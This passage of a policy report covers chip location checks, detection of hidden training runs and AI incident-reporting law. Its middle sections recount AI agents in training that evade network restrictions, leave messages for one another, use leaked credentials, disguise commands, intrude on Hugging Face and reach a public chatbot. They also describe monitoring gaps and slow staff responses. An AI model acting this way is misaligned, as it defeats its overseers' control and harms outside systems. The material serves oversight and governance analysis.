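A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a new random number, so that no one can prepare the reply in advance. The chip signs the number with a built-in secret key, which stops another computer from answering in its place, and sends it back. The server measures how long the exchange took.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip can be no more than 1,000 km away:

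distance ≤ 200 km per ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

It is probably nearer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the chip needs time to compute its reply. (Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, so a determined cheat with a chain of radio links could stretch the limit to 1,500 km.)

The result is a circle on the map rather than an exact position. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore could come from Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, which are in three different countries. It could not come from Inner Mongolia, because the straight-line distance is about 4,400 km and a reply would take at least 44 milliseconds.

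A second server narrows the area. If the chip also replied to a server in Bangkok within 10 milliseconds, it would have to be where the two circles overlap. The overlap is about 570 km wide and 1,400 km long, and covers parts of Thailand and Malaysia, the southern tip of Vietnam, and a lot of sea.

A slow reply is much harder to interpret, because the chip may be far away, the network may be congested or the owner may have added a delay on purpose. Timing can therefore confirm that a chip is where its owner says, but it can't show that a chip is in China unless a trusted server is close to it. If a chip stops replying, investigators might still have a reason to ask its buyer what happened.

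After the December reports about smuggling, Reuters reported that Nvidia planned to introduce location tracking for its chips, according to The Insider. Such a system would do little against smuggling if customers could switch it off. It would also fail if somebody extracted a chip's secret key, because a computer in Singapore could then answer the location checks while the chip ran in Inner Mongolia.

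### When the site, the owner and the developer are in three countries

Even an exact location would not reveal who was using a chip, because a company can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, as Chinese companies commonly do. Singh, citing Nikkei Asia, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. One example in Unemployment Labs' report is a cluster of about 36,000 Blackwells being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. At 2 kW per chip, the cluster would draw about 72 MW, more than the 10²⁶ run above.

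In a hypothetical case, a developer in Hangzhou rents 3,000 Blackwells from a company in Singapore, which keeps them in a data centre in Malaysia. Malaysian officials can inspect the building and demand its power records. Singapore's courts can order the company to produce the rental contract, payment records and logs of who connected. Only Chinese authorities can easily compel the developer to say what it trained, so locating the chips in Malaysia would not be enough to establish this.

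The United States is a fourth jurisdiction, because its export rules still apply to the chips once they are abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended those rules in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a US licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. An owner that later starts renting to such a company needs a licence at that point. The Singapore company would need one even though no American was party to its contract.

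Adding a middleman would not help the developer in Hangzhou, since the rule covers indirect access. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of a restricted company. If the developer paid a start-up in Singapore to do the training, the licence requirement would still apply.

The rule measures computing by "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The threshold is 12 million, added up across linked data centres, which equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips according to a TechCrunch calculation cited by The Vanguard. V3's cluster was well over that limit. But a company that stayed just below it could have done the same training in about five months instead of two (2,048 × 57 ÷ 750 = 156 days). The 10²⁶ run would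 take that company more than ten years. Like the satellite, the threshold detects large runs much more reliably than runs of the size DeepSeek has disclosed.

The rule helps with attribution mainly through the records it creates. Exporters are expected to obtain and keep evidence of a data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data centre's refusal to provide enough information counts as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping anything. US officials could then find part of the chain in an American supplier's files without asking Malaysia or Singapore. The files would be only as reliable as the customer's answers, and a front company that named a false owner could pass the checks.

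Whether such rentals were lawful before November is disputed. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The agency now says an October 2023 rule already barred these arrangements for Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) responds with some mockery, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about past arrangements "contestable". Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

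China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Chinese authorities are unlikely to help Washington enforce a rule they reject, so the evidence will have to come from suppliers, owners and host countries.

If DeepSeek rented its Blackwells abroad, somebody outside China should have a contract, payment records and connection logs from the months before April 2026. Finding them would show that the official was wrong about Inner Mongolia, at least for that run, and the dispute would then be about whether the rules at the time allowed the rental, not about smuggling. If the chips were in Inner Mongolia, DeepSeek, its electricity supplier and whoever delivered the servers hold the records that could settle the question.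 The US government has not said whether it has seen any of them.

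## Unsafe and undeclared training runs: what outsiders can detect

A complete inventory of DeepSeek's chips would not have shown whether anything dangerous happened while they were running. In May and September 2026, agents that OpenAI was training got around network restrictions. The company's monitors and staff detected this, and the public found out because OpenAI published the details. A developer that wanted to hide a run would publish nothing, so several research groups have proposed ways for governments to check what large numbers of chips are doing.

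### Agents that left notes for one another

OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Willison dates the start of one run to 7 May. The next day, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which relied on files stored online although the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to break into Artifactory, the software store that agents later used in the Hugging Face intrusion. It failed, but left a file there. On 12 May an agent that needed a different file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload that file. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the store, partly by using what others had posted.

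| Date | Event | What OpenAI's staff did | What someone outside could have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | An agent in training used a leaked credential to look for a file on Hugging Face | No reported response | Someone using a valid credential |
| 26 May | Agents in training got online without permission; others, in a separate project, used six leaked credentials to create a repository and host a small program on Hugging Face | Around this time, a team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access | New material that appeared to come from ordinary users |
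| 27 June | Agents in a test scanned OpenAI's internal network | On-call staff let the test continue | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |
| 5 July | Staff investigating an outage found an unauthorised user in the store | They closed the known route and resumed tests on 7 July | Artifactory's maker received a report of the weakness on 6 July |
| 20 September | An agent in training reached a public chatbot | Staff stopped the run by hand | Odd questions arriving at the chatbot |

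Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the 27 June alert was one of several warnings OpenAI failed to act on. Responders had traced the activity to the message board. In July, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or understand its importance, although another team had seen it in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

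The May events were more serious because training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. On 11 June OpenAI began training another highly persistent model, which could read messages left by earlier agents. This was apparently the model that later led the Hugging Face intrusion. When OpenAI reviewed one of the runs that produced the intruding model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply, so anyone monitoring only the overall rate would have missed the change.

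After the intrusion, OpenAI knew what to look for and made these findings by searching stored records of the agents' reasoning. No outsider could have searched those records. Hugging Face might have noticed the new repository in May, but its staff would have traced the leaked credentials, like those used in July, to the wrong people. OpenAI has no evidence connecting that repository to the July intrusion. An outsider measuring the data centre's power use would have seen about the same draw whether the agents were solving their tasks or looking for a way out.

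### The September run

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and used the time to strengthen its research systems and expand monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also required staff to pause a run immediately if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

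On 20 September an agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. After several searches failed, it found a gap in the network filter and used it to reach a public chatbot. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. In four of them, it asked for ways to get wider access to the web.

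Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff were then confused about whether to stop it, and did so about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. So the monitoring worked, but the response took at least five times as long as the August rule allowed. The reward signal had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour, so fixing the rewards would not have prevented the escape.

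The chatbot's owner may have a record of the 19 questions, but a question about the capital of France would hardly stand out, and the owner could not have told from it that a model was being trained.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after this incident. It resumed training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If OpenAI had promised another government that it would stay paused, that government would have needed its own way to detect the resumed training during those 22 days.

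OpenAI has since decided to train its frontier models without internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. This should protect outsiders, but it also removes traces such as the Hugging Face repository. If such a run goes wrong and never reaches the internet, nearly all the evidence will be inside the company.

### Declaring, recording, sampling and re-running

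*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check large training runs. (Chinchilla was a language model from Google DeepMind.) If two governments agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP without permission, each would have to declare its AI chips and its developers' large runs. For each run, the developer would keep a training transcript, which contains the code, the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The developer could give inspectors hashes of these files immediately and the files themselves later. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the contents, but inspectors could use them to detect any later change to the files.

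Software built into each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors choose some of these snapshots at random and ask the developer which declared run each came from. If the developer cannot match a snapshot to the transcript of a declared run, it may be hiding a run.

A dishonest developer could invent a transcript, so inspectors also re-run parts of the training it describes. They take one saved copy of the model, train it on the data the transcript lists next, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. If a transcript has 10,000 such stretches between saved copies, re-running 300 takes 3% of the original computing. For a 10²⁶ FLOP run, that is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not much less than DeepSeek used for the whole final training run of V3.

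Inspectors can also test a saved copy of a model on the data it was supposedly trained on last. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) found that models tend to predict data unusually well for a while after training on it, so a false list of training data should leave a detectable mismatch.

| Step | What the scheme needs | What exists |
|---|---|---|
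| Declaring | A register of chips and large runs | Company and export records for some chips, but no international register |
| Recording | Snapshots on the chips, and complete transcripts | Developers save copies of models for their own use, but chips do not normally record snapshots for inspectors |
| Sampling | Inspectors with a right to read the records | No treaty gives inspectors this right |
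| Re-running | A data centre that both sides trust, and reproducible training | Demonstrations on small models |

Reproducing a training run exactly is hard because chips round their results, and thousands of chips working together may add numbers in a different order each time. The tiny differences accumulate, so even a faithful re-run can end with slightly different weights and a completely different hash. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip, but their largest model had only 117 million weights.

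Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty. In May the agents were reading notes that other agents had left in a shared store, so an inspector who re-ran part of that training with an empty store would have seen the agents behave differently. The transcript would therefore have to include everything the agents could read or change.

### How many records to sample

If a hidden run fills 1% of the records, a single random sample misses it 99% of the time. The chance of catching it at least once in 300 samples is

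1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The number of samples inspectors need to catch a run depends on the run's share of the records, not on the total number of records. In a country with a million registered chips, a 10²⁶ run on 32,000 chips for 90 days would account for about 0.8% of a year's records, and inspectors checking 300 samples would catch it 91% of the time. V3's run, on 2,048 chips for 57 days, would account for only 0.03%. Inspectors checking 300 samples would catch it about 9% of the time, and they would need about 9,400 samples to reach 95%.

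This calculation assumes that inspectors recognise an undeclared run whenever they sample one. If they accepted forged transcripts half the time, the chance of catching the 1% run would fall to 78%. If 1% of legitimate records also failed the check because of rounding or lost files, 300 samples would produce about three false alarms, about as many as the real hits from the hidden run.

The calculation also assumes that every chip is known and every record is genuine. Drawing more records will not reveal a chip that is missing from the register. In a country with a million chips, a register that was 97% complete would leave out 30,000, nearly enough for a 10²⁶ run in 90 days.

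OpenAI's experience suggests that records may be incomplete even when no one intends to deceive. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

### Can governments verify large runs?

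The best argument that outsiders can detect a very large training run is that it needs thousands of specialised chips from a few manufacturers. Physical traces can help inspectors find suspicious sites, and chip records can then help establish what the sites were doing. Harack and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology, although they would need time and money to prepare.

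*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, considers the hardest case, in which a state is determined to hide work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Its six layers of verification include security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. The layers are largely independent, so a state would have to defeat several of them to hide a run. If each of three independent layers caught a hidden run half the time, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). But many of the devices had yet to be built or tested against someone trying to cheat.

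The separate devices could also be easier for the US and China to trust. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the relevant chips, and a Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust snapshots recorded by its software. Both governments could examine a simple device attached from outside, though each would still worry that the other had tampered with it.

Inspectors do not have to monitor every chip equally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests exempting data centres whose chips are too few or of the wrong type for a large run, once inspectors have confirmed this in person. The remaining sites should be able to keep serving customers while they show they aren't doing prohibited training. The paper acknowledges that exemptions become risky if several small sites can train one model together.

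Training a model across distant sites is already possible on a modest scale. In 2024 Prime Intellect, a US company, trained a model with 10 billion weights on computers spread across three continents. If someone divided the 32,000 chips of a 10²⁶-operation run among 64 sites, each site would have 500 chips and draw about 0.7 megawatts. The sites would have to exchange updates, which would slow training and create network traffic, but encrypted updates would look much like any other large transfer.

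The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, tries to close this gap with very low limits. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. On the assumptions used for the larger run, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But a hundred unmonitored clusters of that size could reach it in 18 days if the training could be split among them efficiently.

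These limits would also make the treaty far more intrusive. V3's final run used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would have been illegal. Universities and small companies would have to put many of their chips in monitored buildings. MIRI accepts this intrusion because it thinks an uncontrolled race could lead to human extinction. A government that considers that outcome unlikely would probably prefer a higher limit, even if it might miss small runs.

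A fixed limit also weakens as developers learn to do more with less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under MIRI's cap in about four and a half years. The treaty therefore also bans some research into better training methods, but that ban is much harder to verify because an idea can be tested on a few chips or written on a whiteboard.

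### When the method is the danger

The model that led the Hugging Face intrusion had special training for persistence and teamwork. It was still comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a rule based only on FLOP would have treated the two models similarly.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers a partial answer. If inspectors can establish which model, data and code a developer used, they can run safety tests on that model. An agreement could require the model to pass those tests, and so regulate what the model does as well as how much computing went into it.

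But the tests would have to resemble the conditions that cause trouble. ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the intrusion, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure when run with the software and instructions used in its public product. An inspector who gave the model solvable tasks in that setting might well have passed it.

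METR wants independent investigators to ask whether a model's misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether the developer's remedies address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. The brief outside review of the Hugging Face case could not trace the behaviour back to the training in May because that training was outside its scope.

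Developers are reluctant to give outsiders everything such an inquiry would need. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR staff use its offices and internal systems much as employees do, but told its own staff not to share the internal designs of its models. OpenAI removed some findings from what METR could publish about its pilot review, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting designs worth billions of dollars, but a design change can make a model's reasoning harder to read, which would remove much of the evidence OpenAI relied on in this case.

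### Insiders and spies

A few employees may know that a run is dangerous, or that it exists, long before anyone else. In May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages, about three months before the company published its report. If a team member had told METR or a regulator at the time, outsiders might have asked questions before the July intrusion.

In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face case, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.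 The three had been warning colleagues that new designs could make models harder to monitor.

OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. Its security staff had examined their phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to disappear. Disappearing messages are consistent with leaking secrets, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. Even if OpenAI is right about the rules, its remaining staff may be less willing to speak to outside investigators, and the fired researchers say this is already happening.

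California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers. An employee who reported to a foreign government or a treaty inspector would have a weaker claim to protection. In a country hiding a state-run project, such a report might count as espionage.

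Governments have depended on insiders before. The Soviet Union kept a large biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and Western governments learned much about its size from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Insiders can also lie, as an Iraqi informant known as Curveball did when he described mobile weapons laboratories that did not exist. The United States used his story to argue for war in 2003.

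Other countries cannot assess intercepted messages or secret sources that a government refuses to share. The US official who said DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia may have had excellent intelligence, but other countries could not judge it. A tip about a hidden run is more useful if it includes something others can check, such as a building's address, a list of serial numbers or a saved copy of the model.

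## Incident reporting rules: what reaches governments and what crosses borders

An employee who reports a dangerous training run takes a personal risk and may have seen only part of the evidence. A reporting law puts this duty on the company, which usually holds the records connecting an event to a model and a task. Whether those records reach a foreign victim depends on which events the law covers, how long the company may wait and who receives the report.

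### What the rules require

The EU's rules are the most detailed. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs to this class. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026.

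The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign, sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The count starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

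Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Sidhu and colleagues give its reporting deadlines as two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for everything else. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that the article has applied since August 2026, but that later amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 may therefore have little practical effect until those requirements apply.

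California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report certain incidents involving models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must report theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The only incident they must report even if no harm occurs is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

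New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its final version adopts California's definition of a reportable incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced a 72-hour reporting deadline and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

China's main rule covers cybersecurity incidents in general and has applied since November 2025 to organisations that run networks in China. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a sufficiently serious incident within one hour, and most other companies must tell the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China within four. An incident is serious enough if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or costs more than 5 million yuan. Separate rules on generative AI require companies to report illegal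 content that their public services produce, but exempt models that a company hasn't offered to the public in China.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025. It lists 29 kinds of information to record about each one, but does not require anyone to report them. An event counts as an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment.

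The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 are also voluntary. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they cover near misses as well as control incidents. Developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not the agent's final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victim's staff. Developers should then send details to AI centres at NIST and the NSA. Existing legal duties, such as reporting some cyber incidents to CISA, still apply.

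| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Do internal tests and training count? | Can the report go abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (Article 55) and code | "Without undue delay"; 2–15 days under the code | AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities | Disputed for unreleased models | Yes, to foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes, except for deception in a test designed to provoke it | The law lets officials pass it to the federal government but doesn't mention foreign ones |
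| RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours, as announced | New York's Department of Financial Services | Same definition as California's | No duty to tell a foreign government |
| China's cybersecurity rule | 1–4 hours in most cases | Cyberspace Administration, or police and sector regulators | Only if they harm a network in China | No duty; companies need approval to give data to foreign police or courts |
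| OECD framework | None | None | Yes, if harm results | Designed to make different countries' records comparable |
| US control-incident practices | None | Victims, NIST and the NSA | Yes, this is their main subject | Yes, to victims |

### Would the two intrusions have been reportable?

OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a report under the code's five-day limit would have been due by 25 July. But the AI Act doesn't cover research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. The agents took private data, and if any of it belonged to Europeans, that could count as a breach of their rights.

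*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but future incidents may not be. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, notes that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. A duty to report would be harder to establish if only the unreleased model had been involved.

The Medicare intrusion is a weaker case under EU law because the agent apparently reached no patient records and disrupted nothing, and because the victim was outside Europe. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. If it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the reporting deadline would have been five days later, on 17 August. The AI Office would then have known 24 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, but nothing in the Act would have required the Office to tell Australia.

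Neither intrusion is reportable under California's law on the grounds of injury or catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face intrusion might be reportable on the grounds of deception, because METR and Redwood Research found that some agents had disguised their commands. The law's exception for tests probably wouldn't apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking skill, not whether a model deceives its developer. But OpenAI could reasonably argue that small-scale disguises did not materially increase the risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The Medicare agent is not known to have deceived anyone at OpenAI.

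China's rule would not have applied, since neither intrusion is known to have harmed a network in China. Even if the Medicare portal had been Chinese, the rule would have put the duty to report on the organisation running it, which cannot report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Arguably, to the AI Office by 25 July | Doubtful; if so, to the AI Office by 17 August |
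| SB 53 | Doubtful; if so, to California by 4 August | Very unlikely |
| RAISE Act, if it had been in force | Doubtful; if so, to New York by 23 July | Very unlikely |
| China's cybersecurity rule | No | No |
| OECD framework | Fits the definition, but no deadline or recipient | Possibly a hazard rather than an incident |
| US practices, if they had been published | Yes, to Hugging Face, NIST and the NSA, with no deadline | Yes, to Services Australia, NIST and the NSA, with no deadline |

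No binding rule in the table would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government. The US practices would have covered this notification only because the victim was a government agency. If the agent had entered a private Australian clinic, the details would have gone to the clinic and two American agencies under those practices, leaving the clinic to inform the Australian government. In the Hugging Face case, the victim and the developer had the same government, so the US government could have learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, from Hugging Face's report to law enforcement or from California.

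### What the AI Office has received so far

The German wiki case offers a partial test of the European system. Thousands of agents used the site as a message board between 11 May and 2 July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). A Commission spokesman confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when. A report filed in July would have given the AI Office information that was not yet in the news, but researchers had made the case public by 7 September, so a report filed that month might have added little.

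In another case, covered in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report of an incident named after RubyGems, a public registry for software written in the Ruby programming language. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. According to the article, the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before the duty to report applies, though the headline implies that OpenAI broke the rules.

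The AI Office can also formally request information from AI developers. It sent its first requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers can face a fine, and if the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered about the summer's intrusions insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny. This power could produce evidence that a company left out of its report, but the AI Office has to know enough to ask for it, and before September nobody in Brussels would have thought to ask about an Australian health portal.

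### Few countries set a deadline

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no developer of the most advanced models and so depend on information from abroad. The researchers examined laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in 19 countries and territories and at EU level, checked each text against its official version, and recorded both the rules each jurisdiction had and those it lacked.

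Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious AI incidents. Only six set a specific deadline. Two guidelines from India's computer emergency response team allow six hours, and a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts allows 72. The other three are European: Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a related article for systems that the AI Office supervises directly, and the code of practice. The remaining 21 provisions use words such as "promptly", leave the deadline to future rules or don't include one. They argue that a company can't clearly breach a duty with no deadline.

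Nineteen of the 27 provisions also state no consequence for failing to report. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU has a binding rule in force that requires AI providers to report serious incidents. Ten jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, have no reporting rule of their own, though France and Germany are among the ten only because they rely on EU law. South Korea has a binding AI law that applies above a threshold of computing power, but the country's only reporting rule is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. The Korean government was consulting on a new notice that might partly fill this gap.

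Many countries route reports of AI incidents through channels built for other purposes, such as reporting data breaches or money laundering. This saves time because the regulator already has powers over the companies. But an AI incident that exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not trigger any of these reporting duties. On the evidence so far, the Medicare intrusion was an incident of this kind.

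The study is a working paper that excludes defence and national security, and its researchers used AI models to help extract provisions. It counts a short recommendation and a major statutory duty as one provision each. Even so, most of the jurisdictions it covers would have to learn about a foreign model's intrusion from the victim, the press or a company that reports it voluntarily.

It also found no body responsible for combining reports from several developers. Such a body would have been useful in the Irregular cases, because each developer could have filed an accurate report on its own model without any regulator realising that the intrusions had a common cause.

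### Testing the alarm

A country that receives incident reports still has to decide which ones to raise with other governments. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for this decision and tests them on ten cases. An incident must first have AI as a cause and fall within the rules' scope. The country then escalates it immediately, even without confirmed harm, if it involves theft of model weights, a developer's loss of control, or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The remaining criteria are whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether the harm crosses borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether the incident was a near miss that exposes a wider weakness.

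For each case, the researchers considered what evidence would have been available at different times, then varied the facts to see when the result changed. Five cases led to full escalation, including AI-assisted espionage by a state and an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence. Two led to a lower-level alert. The criteria ruled out the other three: an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, a military targeting case outside the scope of existing rules, and a credible warning that had not been passed on.

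The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with an obvious AI cause, and less well on harm that builds up from many small events. In one case, a chatbot produced sexualised deepfakes at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Few of the images would have reached the severity threshold alone, so only the criterion for patterns brought the case to the right level. Gomez and colleagues note that California's law and the EU's both assess incidents one at a time, whereas EU banking rules require banks to group computer failures that share a cause.

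They also criticise rules that require reports only after harm is confirmed, even when the developer cannot see what happens outside its systems. If a model helps someone plan a biological attack, the developer may have a record of the conversation but not know whether anyone carried out the plan. International health rules already deal with a similar problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

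Two other weaknesses concern definitions. Developers have no practical way to test for "serious harm to a person's health". California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is easy to test, but it excludes moderately severe incidents, such as a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. Ongoing harms don't fit any of the systems well. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule that treated this as a reportable incident would be triggered permanently, so the researchers suggest issuing an alert when the rate changes abnormally.

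Ten cases are enough to find weaknesses but not to estimate how often the criteria would fail, and the researchers were judging a system they had designed. The criterion of loss of developer control would probably have been enough to escalate both the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions of 2026 without an argument about severity. But nobody could have applied the criteria to the Medicare case until OpenAI searched its logs.

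### Why reports are hard to share

Because definitions of an incident differ, even honest reports are hard to combine, and US and EU counts would cover different events. A near miss counts under the US practices but not under the OECD's definition. The US practices exclude cases where an agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions, but if such a case caused serious harm in Europe, the agent's developer might still have to report it.

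Secrecy also limits what a government can pass on. A useful report may reveal an unrepaired weakness, a victim's name or part of a model's design. Pustozerova and colleagues surveyed 23 experts on reporting attacks against AI agents, and some warned that the reports could leak data or that attackers could target the reporting system. Privacy law may also restrict sharing when an agent's memory contains information about its users. Once the NSA has combined a company's report with intelligence, it may be unable to share the result even with an ally.

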